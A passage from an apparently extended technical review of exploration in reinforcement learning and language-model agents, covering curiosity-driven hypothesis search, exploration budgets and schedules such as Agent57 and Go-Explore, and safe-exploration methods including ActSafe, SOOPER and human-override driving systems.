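Scientific research also needs a way to choose questions. In *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a language model starts with a dataset and no research question. It proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them, and uses the results to choose what to test next. The search favours a hypothesis if testing it changes the model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

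To measure this, it asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. Suppose that in ten tries each way, the model answers yes eight times before seeing the results and never afterwards. The formula adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the counts, so the estimated belief starts at 9/12, or 0.75. With all 20 answers pooled, it falls to 9/22, or 0.41. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the result counts as a surprise. If the model had answered yes five times after seeing the results, the belief would have fallen only to 14/22, or 0.64, and the result would not have counted.

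Agarwal and colleagues compared this with asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and using the answers to guide the search. People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technical subjects then rated the hypotheses.

| What guided the search | Findings that surprised the experts | Experts' average rating for interest |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 |
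| Asking if it is surprising | 11% | 0.76 |
| Asking if it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 |
| Asking if it is useful | 21% | 0.73 |

The first column suggests that a model's changes of belief predict what will surprise experts much better than its opinion about what is surprising. Designers who use a language model as a judge may therefore get better results by measuring how evidence changes its beliefs than by asking for its opinion.

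The second column shows that experts found the surprising results no more interesting than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interestingness is too vague to guide a search, and cite studies in which scientists disagreed widely about the merits of research. Alternatively, surprise may be only a small part of what makes a result interesting, since an unexpected relationship between two variables in a dataset may not matter to anyone. The experts also gave high ratings to everything, which would hide any real differences.

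### How closely models and people agree

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison because many people can judge the same short problem. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting competition problems were, from 0 to 100, and gave the same problems to 12 language models from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers randomly split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. By this standard, the best models predicted the average opinion about as well as other people did.

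However, there were only 18 problems, and the researchers included one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", as a deliberately dull example. It is easy to rate that below a competition problem, and with so few problems, one such easy case can raise a correlation considerably.

The models did worse at matching the range of opinion. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 30 and the other half rates it 90. A model that always answers 60 has the right average, but its answers are 30 points away from everyone's. On a measure of this kind, two groups of people differed by 9.5 points. Most models differed from people by 15 to 22 points, and the closest by 12.4. Pooling the answers of four models reduced the difference to 9.1, so a system using several models could represent a range of tastes better than one using a single model.

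The models also seemed to base their ratings on different reasons than people did. For the average person, difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest ratings. For most of the models built for extended reasoning, it accounted for about 90% or more. Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose most common reason for finding a problem interesting was that its statement was simple and elegant, followed by its solution needing no sophisticated techniques. An agent guided by a judge whose interest ratings mostly track difficulty would pass over such problems in favour of harder ones.

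Agreement was weakest on problems written by language models. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.34 with people's, which could be due to chance. On human-written problems, the correlations ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9, but the models that agreed best with people there were not reliably better on the model-written problems. This is a concern for systems like OMNI-EPIC, in which language models both invent the tasks and judge them. The test was small, though, and people's opinions of the model-written problems may have varied too little for any judge to predict them well.

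### Whose taste, and how new

A language model doesn't learn the taste of any particular person. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Science News that language models are "super normie" because they roughly average everything on the internet. Togelius added that this might help when the aim is something "novel but not too novel". For a robot learning to use a kitchen, ordinary taste is probably good enough. Mishra and colleagues point out that a mathematics tutor should match its students' level, while a system that chooses research problems may need a higher standard. Their own participants included neither beginners nor professional mathematicians. Mishra and colleagues also suggest that people's taste may shift towards the models' as people rely on models to choose problems.

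Something new to an agent may be familiar to people or new to everyone. Nearly all the evidence concerns things that are familiar to people. Opening a chest was new to the agent in SENSEI, but GPT-4 had presumably read about thousands of chests. The tasks that most impressed Clune in OMNI-EPIC included dodgeball, soccer with two goals, and clearing dishes from restaurant tables. Faldor and colleagues could not find the same environments online, but the elements of these tasks were familiar.

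Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, told Science News that such systems are not truly open-ended, because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. In the same article, Clune suggested that a system with a growing archive might depart from its human origins and "sail into uncharted waters". The archive gives a fixed model new material to compare and combine. But an unprecedented idea often looks pointless until someone has built on it, as the right route through Lehman and Stanley's maze did. A model trained on past judgments may reject such an idea for the same reasons people would.

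Measuring changes in a model's beliefs avoids part of this difficulty. A result can surprise the model without resembling anything people have called interesting, because it only has to contradict what the model expected. In AutoDiscovery, though, the same model proposes the hypotheses, so the system can test only the ideas that model generates.

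## Limiting how much and when the agent explores

Every filter so far uses a formula, a goal or a language model to decide which novelty is worth pursuing. A designer can avoid that decision by limiting the share of its time that an agent spends on novelty of any kind. An agent with a 5% limit might spend all its exploring time in front of a noisy television, but it would still have 95% of its time for the task.

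A limit on the share of time spent exploring may also be easier to set than a bonus, because it doesn't depend on the size of the task's rewards or of the bonus. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) point out in *When should agents explore?* that the right scale for a bonus can change with the size of those rewards, and as the bonus itself grows or fades.

### Exploring at random, and less over time

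The ε-greedy rule is the simplest way to limit exploration. With ε fixed at 0.01, the agent takes a random action on about one step in a hundred for as long as it runs. Designers often start ε at 1 instead and lower it to 0 or nearly 0, because the agent knows least at the beginning. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes this version. *DataMaster* (2026), a system that does AI research on its own, has an optional schedule that multiplies the weight on exploration by 0.99 at each step until the weight reaches a minimum.

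The minimum matters when something worth finding is rare or appears late. Suppose ε starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, with no minimum. The agent will take about 100 random actions in total, nearly all in the first few hundred steps. The chance that it takes even one after step 1,000 is about 0.4%, so it will almost certainly never try a door that first opens at step 5,000.

If the agent's rate of random actions never falls below 1%, it keeps exploring, but slowly. At that rate, if a door is open for only one step in every 10,000, the agent will take a random action while it is open about once in a million steps.

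### Letting the score set the schedule

The right schedule differs between tasks, so DeepMind built an agent that adjusts its own schedule. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) trains 32 policies together. One ignores novelty, and the others add a curiosity bonus to the game's score, each giving it more weight than the last. The bonus combines novelty within the current game with novelty over all of training, which Random Network Distillation measures. The more curious policies also give less weight to distant rewards.

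An earlier agent, Never Give Up, gave all of its policies equal time. Agent57 divides the time with a bandit, an algorithm for choosing among options whose payoffs it has to learn by trying them. Many copies of the agent play at once, and each copy runs its own bandit:

1. Before each game, the bandit picks one of the 32 policies.
2. The copy plays the whole game with that policy and records the score, leaving out the curiosity bonus.
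3. The bandit rates each policy by its average score over the last 160 games, plus an allowance for policies it has tried less often.
4. For the next game, it picks the policy with the highest rating half the time and a random one otherwise.

Old games drop out of the record because the policies keep changing, and a policy that scored badly a thousand games ago may have improved since.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, compared with 51 for Never Give Up. The bandit also helped without curiosity. Another agent beat the benchmark in 54 games, up from 52, when it used a bandit only to set how much weight to give distant rewards. Agent57 was more consistent than its rivals, but DeepMind's MuZero had a higher average score despite failing completely in some games.

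Agent57 also needed a lot of practice. It passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. Later agents learn much faster. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a successor scored about 41,000 points in Alien after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion.

The bandit's choices show why one fixed schedule wouldn't suit every game. In Gravitar and James Bond, curious policies did best early in training and less curious ones did best later, which fits a decaying schedule. In H.E.R.O., a very curious policy did best almost throughout training.

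However, the bandit credits a policy only with the points it scores, not with what the other policies learn from its games. A curious policy might find the way to a key, die before using it, and get no credit even if another policy later won by the same route. The random picks limit this problem by giving each policy at least about 1.6% of the games on average. The bandit also has no basis for favouring any policy if none has scored.

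### Returning before exploring

Agent57 chooses how curious to be once per game. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that where in the game the agent explores also matters. An agent can forget how to get back to a promising place, which they call detachment, or its exploratory actions can throw it off course on the way there, which they call derailment.

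Suppose the edge of the explored area is 100 steps away, and each step has a 5% chance of being random. The agent has only a 0.6% chance of getting there without a random action, and in Montezuma's Revenge one wrong move can be fatal. If the agent knew the way, it could arrive every time by making the trip without exploring. It could then take five random actions in a row, the same number it would have averaged over the 100 steps.

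Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached in a game. It treats frames as the same place if they look alike when shrunk to a coarse image. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns there by restoring a saved state, and acts at random. It adds each new place to the archive along with the actions that led there, and replaces the route to a known place when it finds a better one. In a second stage, a policy learns from the best routes while the game randomly disturbs its actions, because a memorised list of moves would fail as soon as anything went differently.

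| Game | Best earlier algorithm | Average human | Go-Explore | Go-Explore with knowledge of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

The comparison leaves out Agent57, which had scored in Pitfall! under easier test conditions. Go-Explore also taught a simulated robot arm to put an object on a chosen shelf in 99% of trials. An agent with a count-based bonus never earned a reward on this task, even after training on 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore used for exploration.

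The last column of the table comes from specifying which features Go-Explore uses to distinguish one place from another, such as the room number and the keys the player holds. Doing so raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge about 40-fold. So even a rule about when to explore can depend heavily on someone's judgment of which differences matter.

Restoring a saved game also undoes every mistake, whereas a robot can't undo damage from a fall. Ecoffet and colleagues tested a version that returns to earlier states using a learned policy instead, but it could still start a new game whenever it died.

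### Choosing the moment

Pîslar and colleagues studied when agents should explore. They compare learning to explore with learning to ride a bicycle, which people do in long stretches of practice. ε-greedy exploration is more like turning a pedal once every few minutes in the middle of other activities, and nobody would learn to ride that way.

Their agent switches between exploiting, when it pursues only the game's score, and exploring, when it either acts at random or pursues only a Random Network Distillation bonus. A switch can be blind, for example after every 100 steps, or a signal of uncertainty can trigger it. The main signal they tested measures how far the agent's recent experience differed from its expectations:

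discrepancy = |value estimated k steps ago − rewards received since − value estimated now|

If the agent expected 10 points, has since collected 2 and now expects 3 more, the discrepancy is 5. The full formula also discounts later rewards. Because typical discrepancies vary between games and shrink during training, the agent keeps adjusting its threshold so that switches occur at a chosen average rate, such as once every 100 steps.

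Each version ran three times on seven Atari games. On average, switching modes within a game beat both ε-greedy exploration and choosing one mode for a whole game. The share of time spent exploring didn't predict the score, so when the agent explored mattered too. Starting in explore mode reliably helped in some games and hurt in others.

The evidence that choosing the moment to explore helps is weaker. In most of the detailed comparisons, the uncertainty signal did not clearly beat blind switching, though it did in Frostbite. In that game, where a random action can easily kill the player, blind switching also worked better at random moments than at regular intervals. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that random timing helped because some games, by luck, had very little exploration.

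Like prediction error, the signal doesn't fade in the face of pure chance, so a slot machine with unpredictable payouts would keep triggering exploration.

### Budgets for language models

During training, language models explore mainly through randomness in the choice of each word, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Let it Calm* (2025) starts each answer at a high temperature and lowers it as the answer gets longer.

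Exploration can also fade before the designer intends it to. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. The randomness of the model's output fell by three quarters within 40 training steps, and its accuracy then levelled off. A penalty for moving away from the original model, reduced in stages and removed after 80 steps, kept the output varied for longer and let accuracy keep improving.

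Developers also have to divide a limited number of attempts among training problems. Usually every problem gets the same number, often eight. But a group of answers that are all right or all wrong teaches the model nothing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, found that this wasted more than 40% of attempts. They instead give more attempts to problems where they expect the most learning:

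value of N attempts = (1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N) × p(1 − p)²

p is the model's current success rate on the problem. The first factor is the chance that the attempts include both right and wrong answers, and the second estimates how much the model would improve if they do. For a problem with a 1% success rate, that chance is 7.7% with eight attempts and 61% with 93, the number some hard problems received. Allocating attempts this way raised average scores on mathematics tests by 2 to 4 points without increasing the total number of attempts. But the formula selects for problems the model can learn from, and it gives no value to a problem the model has never solved.

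A deployed language-model agent may have a limited number of steps or tool calls, such as web searches. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) keeps the agent informed of how much it has left, so it can decide whether to pursue a lead or try another. *DORA Explorer* (2026) lets the agent choose at each step whether to explore and how strongly.

Models have often chosen badly how much to explore and when. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models 48 guesses to find the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. A simple rule spread 80% of its guesses across the whole range and used the rest near the best point found so far. On average, it found a point 97% as high as the tallest peak, while GPT-5 averaged 72%. On a similar search through a branching tree, GPT-5 averaged 63%, compared with 96% for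 a simple rule.

Splitting the 48 guesses in the tree among four separate runs of GPT-5 and keeping the best result raised its score to 94%. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting can't improve on the best possible single run, so the model must have used its guesses poorly, probably by committing to one branch too early. They tested GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, so these results may understate what it could do.

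A designer can keep an agent from committing early by reserving steps for exploration before the agent learns its task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games for up to 100 steps, then summarise what they found. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks using each summary.

| Model that explored | Share of important features found | Change in task success, in percentage points |
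|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |

The same exploration budget therefore helped or hurt depending on the model. The size of the budget also mattered. In the household tasks, notes from only ten steps of exploration made the small model do worse than no notes at all. Training models only on tasks made them explore less, but adding one exploration exercise for every five tasks made the exploration phase useful to small models as well.

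The agents faced no penalty for those exploratory steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, penalises them by counting every action and squaring the agent's efficiency relative to a human baseline. An agent that needs 200 actions where the baseline is 100 scores 25% on that level. Later levels also count for more, which rewards agents that carry over what they learned on earlier ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this scoring strongly favours planning over trial and error.

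### One step can be enough

In a game, the worst an exploratory step can do is end the game. Suppose instead that an agent explores on 1% of a million steps, and that each exploratory step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm. It takes 10,000 such steps, so its chance of avoiding harm is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A limit of 1% sounds cautious, but this agent will probably do irreversible harm. A smaller budget improves the odds:

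| Share of steps spent exploring | Exploratory steps | Chance of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99% |

If each exploratory step also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding something valuable, an agent with 100 exploratory steps has only about a 1% chance of finding it. The schedule that shrank by 1% per step gave the agent about 100 random actions, which made it likely to miss the door and would make it just as likely to avoid an equally rare disaster. A budget lowers the chance of both because it limits exploration regardless of what the agent might find.

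A percentage also doesn't limit the total number of exploratory steps. If the agent with the 1% budget ran for ten million steps, it would take 100,000 exploratory steps, and its chance of avoiding harm would fall to about 1 in 22,000. A thousand copies taking 100 exploratory steps each would reach the same total, and would almost certainly cause harm at least once.

The calculation assumes that every exploratory step is equally risky, which is rarely true. When some situations are more dangerous than others, better timing can help. If the agent could take half of its exploratory steps in a simulator, its chance of avoiding harm would rise from 37% to 61%. In *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, the essayist Gwern similarly proposes beginning each training episode with a short period in which nothing the agent does earns or loses reward. A robot hand could then shake and stretch to learn how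 it works before the task begins. But Gwern acknowledges that a robot that flailed about whenever someone switched it on could damage things around it, even if it lost no reward for doing so.

A budget also doesn't limit how much harm one step can do. An agent with a single exploratory step could use it to delete the only copy of a company's records. Making each step safer requires more than a schedule, such as a mentor who takes over when there is most to learn, or a restriction to policies that the agent has grounds to believe will keep harm below a stated limit.

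### When novelty arrives unevenly

A fixed exploration rate also works poorly when the environment changes in bursts. Suppose a warehouse robot takes 1,000 steps a day and may explore on ten of them. For 99 days nothing changes, and it uses those steps on shelves it has already explored. On day 100, a new machine arrives that takes 300 exploratory steps to understand. At ten steps a day, the robot needs 30 days. If it had been able to save its exploratory steps until then, it would have 1,000 available and could finish that day.

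The drawback of saving is that the robot can do all of its exploring around the machine at once, when it knows least about it. If each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the total risk would be 26% whether the robot took the steps all at once or spread them over a month. But over a month, someone might notice the robot reaching too close to the blades and stop it. Capping savings at perhaps 50 steps would let the robot respond to change and still give people some time to react.

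An uncertainty signal can shift exploration towards the new machine, but the adjustable threshold used by Pîslar and colleagues partly undoes this. To keep the average rate of exploration the same, the threshold falls on quiet days until trivial surprises trigger exploration, and rises when a lot is new. Sotirchos and colleagues set looser limits. Their agent has a maximum number of steps for reaching the edge of familiar territory and another for pursuing its main goal from there, but it can move on early if it reaches a state it has rarely visited.

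Designers could also measure the exploration budget in novelty instead of steps, so that the robot would use almost none of it on familiar shelves and have plenty left for the machine. They would then need a way to measure novelty, and if they used prediction error, one noisy television could use up the whole budget.

Basing the exploration budget on possible harm would address the danger more directly. A thousand steps in a simulator might then use none of the budget, while one step beside the blades might require more than the robot had saved up. But someone, or the robot itself, would have to predict what that step could do before the robot took it.

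## Exploring only where the outcome is predicted to be safe

An agent that has learned a model of its environment can use it to predict harm as well as novelty. Before a robot reaches past a stack of glasses, it can estimate how likely its arm is to knock them over and choose another movement if the risk is too high. Filters that rate novelty by learnability, usefulness, beauty or human interest don't make this estimate, so an unfamiliar chemical that explodes when heated could score well on all four.

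### A limit on cost

Designers usually give the agent a cost signal as well as the task reward. The cost measures harm, for example 1 for each collision. The agent then has to solve a constrained decision problem:

maximise expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

Here d is the maximum cost the designers will accept per episode. They could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but the agent could then collide whenever doing so gained more points than the penalty removed. If a collision loses 10 points and a shortcut through a crowd gains 15, the best policy takes the shortcut even if it causes one collision.

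Many algorithms for this problem apply the limit only to the finished policy. A common method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight whenever the agent exceeds the limit, so the agent learns where the limit is partly by exceeding it. This does no damage in a simulator, but a robot learning in a real kitchen must meet a stricter requirement called safe exploration, which means that every policy it tries while learning must also keep the expected cost below d.

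Even this requirement limits only the average. If the limit is an average of one collision per episode, a policy that has no collisions in 99 episodes and 100 in the next satisfies it.

### Widening a safe set

In *ActSafe* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues describe an algorithm that provably meets the harder demand, under certain assumptions. It starts with a safe set, which here means policies that the designers have grounds to believe keep the cost below the limit. They might get these policies from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

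1. Fit a model to all the data so far. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state (μ) and gives an error bar (σ).
2. Work out each safe policy's worst-case cost, which is its highest expected cost under any model that fits the data. A model fits if its predictions stay within β error bars of μ everywhere.
3. Add new policies to the safe set if they are similar enough to a policy already in it.
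4. Run the safe policy that is expected to meet the most epistemic uncertainty, and add the results to the data.

The rules for admitting a policy and for choosing the next one to run are:

admit a new policy if: worst-case cost of a safe policy + the most that the new policy's cost could exceed that policy's cost ≤ d

run next: the safe policy with the largest expected total of σ over an episode

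The agent therefore judges each policy's safety by the worst outcome that remains plausible, but estimates optimistically how much it will learn. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises the task reward within the safe set.

Suppose a robot waiter must carry drinks as fast as it can while spilling an average of no more than 10 ml per trip. Its designers know that speeds 1 and 2 are safe, and they assume that each step up in speed adds at most 3 ml to the average spill. The table gives the highest plausible average spill at each speed.

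| Speed | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ml | 5 ml | 5 ml |
| 2 | 8 ml | 5 ml | 5 ml |
| 3 | 11 ml | 8 ml | 7 ml |
| 4 | 14 ml | 11 ml | 10 ml |
| 5 | 17 ml | 14 ml | 13 ml |

At the start, the average spill at speed 2 could be from 2 to 8 ml. Speed 3 could therefore spill up to 8 + 3 = 11 ml, which is over the limit. The robot is less certain about speed 2 than about speed 1, so it tries speed 2 in the first round and finds that the average there is between 3 and 5 ml. The worst case for speed 3 falls to 5 + 3 = 8 ml, so the robot adds speed 3 to the safe set.

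Speed 3 is now the most uncertain of the permitted speeds, so the robot tests it in the second round and finds that its average is between 6 and 7 ml. This lowers the worst case for speed 4 to 7 + 3 = 10 ml, which just meets the limit. Speed 5 is still not permitted.

Curiosity helps here because the safe set grows only when the agent collects data near its edge. An agent that pursued only task reward might settle on the best policy in its initial safe set and never gather the data needed to find a better one.

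The proof shows that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps the expected cost within the limit, and the agent eventually finds nearly the best policy that the safe set can reach by such steps. That may not be the best safe policy. If speeds 5 and 6 spill too much but the tray steadies at speed 7, the waiter will never discover that speed 7 is safe. The search may also take a long time, because the number of episodes the proof requires grows with at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

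### What caution costs

In one test by As and colleagues, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright, and any rotation above a set speed counted as a safety violation. Each agent explored for ten episodes and then planned the swing with the model it had learned. ActSafe never exceeded the limit while exploring. A version without pessimism, which used the model's best estimate and ignored its error bars, did exceed it, as did OPAX, an algorithm that seeks out uncertainty with no safety constraint. But ActSafe earned a lower reward than either of them. Pessimism excludes some policies that are in fact safe, presumably including one with a better swing.

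The constraint can also shorten exploration. In another task, an agent had to balance a pole on a sliding cart and earned a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre. ActSafe learned enough in a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million, because the constraint left ActSafe less to explore.

For robots that work from camera images, the researchers used a more practical version. It replaces the error bars with disagreement among several neural networks, and adds a multiple of that disagreement to the predicted cost instead of searching for the worst plausible model. Because an untrained network can't predict what is safe, every algorithm in the comparison got a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 full episodes, or about 4% of training) in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the limit much less than its three rivals,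 and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In three tasks with rare rewards, it did far better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and broke the limit once.

These are good results, but the proof doesn't cover this version, and "safe" here meant a cost of up to 25 in each 1,000-step episode. A real robot would also need a harmless place for its first 200,000 steps.

### What the guarantee assumes

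The proof needs the designers to supply a good deal of knowledge:

- **A known cost.** The agent can calculate the cost of any state and action.
- **Smooth dynamics.** A small change in a state or action makes only a small difference to the next state and the cost, and the designers know how large that difference can be.
- **Calibrated uncertainty.** With high probability, the truth lies within the model's error bars everywhere and in every episode.
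- **An initial safe set.** The designers know at least one safe policy.

The agent also gets a fresh start after each episode, which a robot that has fallen down a staircase does not.

Critics have focused on how these methods set the width of their error bars. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines SafeOpt, an older family of algorithms that tune a machine's settings while trying to keep it safe. These algorithms calculate their error bars from an upper bound on how irregular the unknown function can be. The paper argues that engineers can't derive such a bound from what they normally know. ActSafe's proof relies on a similar bound for the dynamics.

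A bound that is too low or too high causes problems. Suppose the waiter's true average at speed 2 is 4 ml. If speed 3 adds 8 ml instead of the assumed maximum of 3 ml, the robot will classify speed 3 as safe after the first round and spill an average of 12 ml a trip. If the designers instead assume that each increase in speed could add up to 7 ml, the robot can never go faster than speed 2, because even if it knew the average at speed 2 exactly, the worst case for speed 3 would be 11 ml.

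*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, as long as safety depends on this bound, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the bound from data, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Designers then don't have to guess the bound, but data from explored regions can reveal how irregular unexplored regions are only if the two are alike in some way.

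### Overriding an action at the last moment

A simpler approach is to let the agent learn without restrictions and check each action just before the machine carries it out. If the action looks dangerous, a safety filter replaces it with a safer one. Designers can add such a filter to almost any learning algorithm.

A filter that blocks unsafe actions can make exploration arbitrarily bad, according to As and colleagues. For example, a curious robot might head for an unfamiliar staircase and be stopped by the filter at the top step. Because it learns nothing about the stairs, they stay novel and keep attracting it, and it may spend the day returning to the top step. ActSafe would instead exclude policies that lead down the stairs and pick one from which the robot could learn something.

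*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that a last-moment filter need not have this effect in the long run. If the filter is permissive enough, the agent can treat it as part of the environment and learn in the usual way. Its final policy, run through the same filter, then does as well as the best safe policy. In simulated robot tasks, the filtered agents never broke the safety rules during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. But the theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes, and it requires a filter that blocks dangerous actions and little else, which can only be built by someone who already knows a lot about what is dangerous.

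Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build the override from a conservative policy, such as one trained in a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent take an exploratory action only if:

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come < d

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the action and then follows the conservative policy to the end. If the limit is 10 and the agent has used up 4, it takes the action when the estimate is 5 but switches to the conservative policy when the estimate is 7.

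SOOPER also gives the agent a reason not to stay at the top of the stairs. The agent practises in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the conservative policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there, so it learns to avoid being overridden whenever it can earn more by itself.

SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the task reward and optimizes the two together. Wendl and colleagues count this as an advantage over ActSafe, which starts with a phase of pure exploration and may perform the task arbitrarily badly until that phase ends. They prove that SOOPER keeps expected cost within the limit in every episode and that its total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, the car stayed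 within the limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the conservative policy.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that, from every state, the conservative policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. A policy that drives carefully on a dry road might not meet that standard once exploration has put the car into a skid.

### Caution that gets an agent stuck

Because a limit on average cost allows rare disasters, some designers instead limit the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can stop an agent from exploring. In their maze, a short path to the goal costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there. A longer path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short path costs 0.85 ×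 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7 on average, which is within the limit. In the worst 5% of episodes it costs 20, so an agent whose limit applies to those episodes should take the long path.

An agent that considered only average cost took the short path in all ten runs. A risk-averse agent found the long path in six runs, but only three when the guard appeared 10% of the time. The researchers saw it get stuck and take neither path. They suggest that it overestimated the cost of the long path and didn't explore enough to correct the mistake.

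Their own agent, ORAC, explores unfamiliar actions by using the high end of its reward estimates and the low end of its cost estimates, while the policy it is learning stays risk-averse. It found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the rarer one. However, ORAC assumes that unfamiliar actions have low cost, which is the reverse of ActSafe's rule. It aims for a policy that is safe after training, and McCarthy and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

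*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same choice for robots that can't fully control their movements, such as those that skid on unknown ground or push objects of unknown weight. In the method's strictest form, a place counts as safe only if the danger there is below a threshold, a slip on the way can't carry the robot somewhere dangerous, and the robot can get back to where it started. The researchers compared the method with an earlier one that ignores slips.

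| Test | Earlier method: reached goal / broke limit | Safe Stochastic Explorer: reached goal / broke limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 35% / 65% | 100% / 0% |
| Open ground | 42% / 50% | 70% / 7% |
| Open ground, relaxing caution when stuck | 48% / 51% | 88% / 10% |
| Pushing past unknown objects | 36% / 51% | 82% / 4% |

On the slippery grid, the robot moved in the chosen direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slid off diagonally. In the object test, a simulated arm had to get across a table of identical-looking containers, which weighed from 0.25 to 5 kg, without tipping any of them more than about 18 degrees. The robot treated the unknown weights as if they were random slipping. When the researchers set it to assume more randomness, it never broke the tilt limit but reached the goal in 76% of trials instead of 82%. A real arm also managed the task with crisp tubes full of rocks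 and packing foam. In the open-ground and object tests, the robot had no guaranteed way back.

In the third row of the table, the robot narrows its error bars by 1% each time it finds nowhere safe to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. If its errors follow a bell curve, the true danger at a given place will exceed the upper end of the narrowest error bars about 7% of the time. Narrowing the error bars raised the success rate considerably, but it made the robot accept more risk without learning anything new about the ground.

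### When curiosity calls for help

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use surprise to make a car more careful instead of more adventurous. Their system, SAGE, computes a quantity that they call fear:

fear = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × model uncertainty

When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes the wheel. The expert may be a person or another program. Curiosity, measured by recent prediction error, sets the threshold:

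threshold = maximum − curiosity × (maximum − minimum)

Suppose the fear threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as curiosity rises from 0 to 1. A car with a fear value of 0.5 keeps driving on a familiar road, where the threshold is 0.8. On a very unfamiliar road, the threshold is 0.3, so the expert takes over. The car later learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than its own.

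The researchers trained SAGE on traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, including versions in which other vehicles behaved dangerously. In 100 dangerous scenarios it had not trained on, SAGE collided 13.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for another method that predicts danger and 43.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. SAGE also reached the goal in all 80 trials with a small wheeled robot. A conventional route planner reached the goal in 18 of the 40 trials with moving obstacles.

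These figures don't isolate the effect of the adjustable threshold, because SAGE also had an expert to learn from and the methods it was compared with in the driving tests did not. In another test, the car switched to a new route after 1,000 episodes, but the expert was a program that had already trained on that route, so the route was new only to the learner. A car that encounters something new to everyone may have no such expert.

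The signal can also come late, because prediction error rises only after something surprising has happened. On a familiar road, the error stays low until a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, so the car does not lower its threshold beforehand.

### Predicting the least familiar places

Error bars, like the noise estimates of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, are themselves predictions, and both are least reliable in the novel states a curious agent is trying to reach.

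ActSafe's proof and Safe Stochastic Explorer both use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose error bars widen with distance from the data. A setting called the length scale determines how fast. In a standard version, after one exact observation, the uncertainty at a distance x from it is:

uncertainty = maximum uncertainty × √(1 − exp(−x²/L²))

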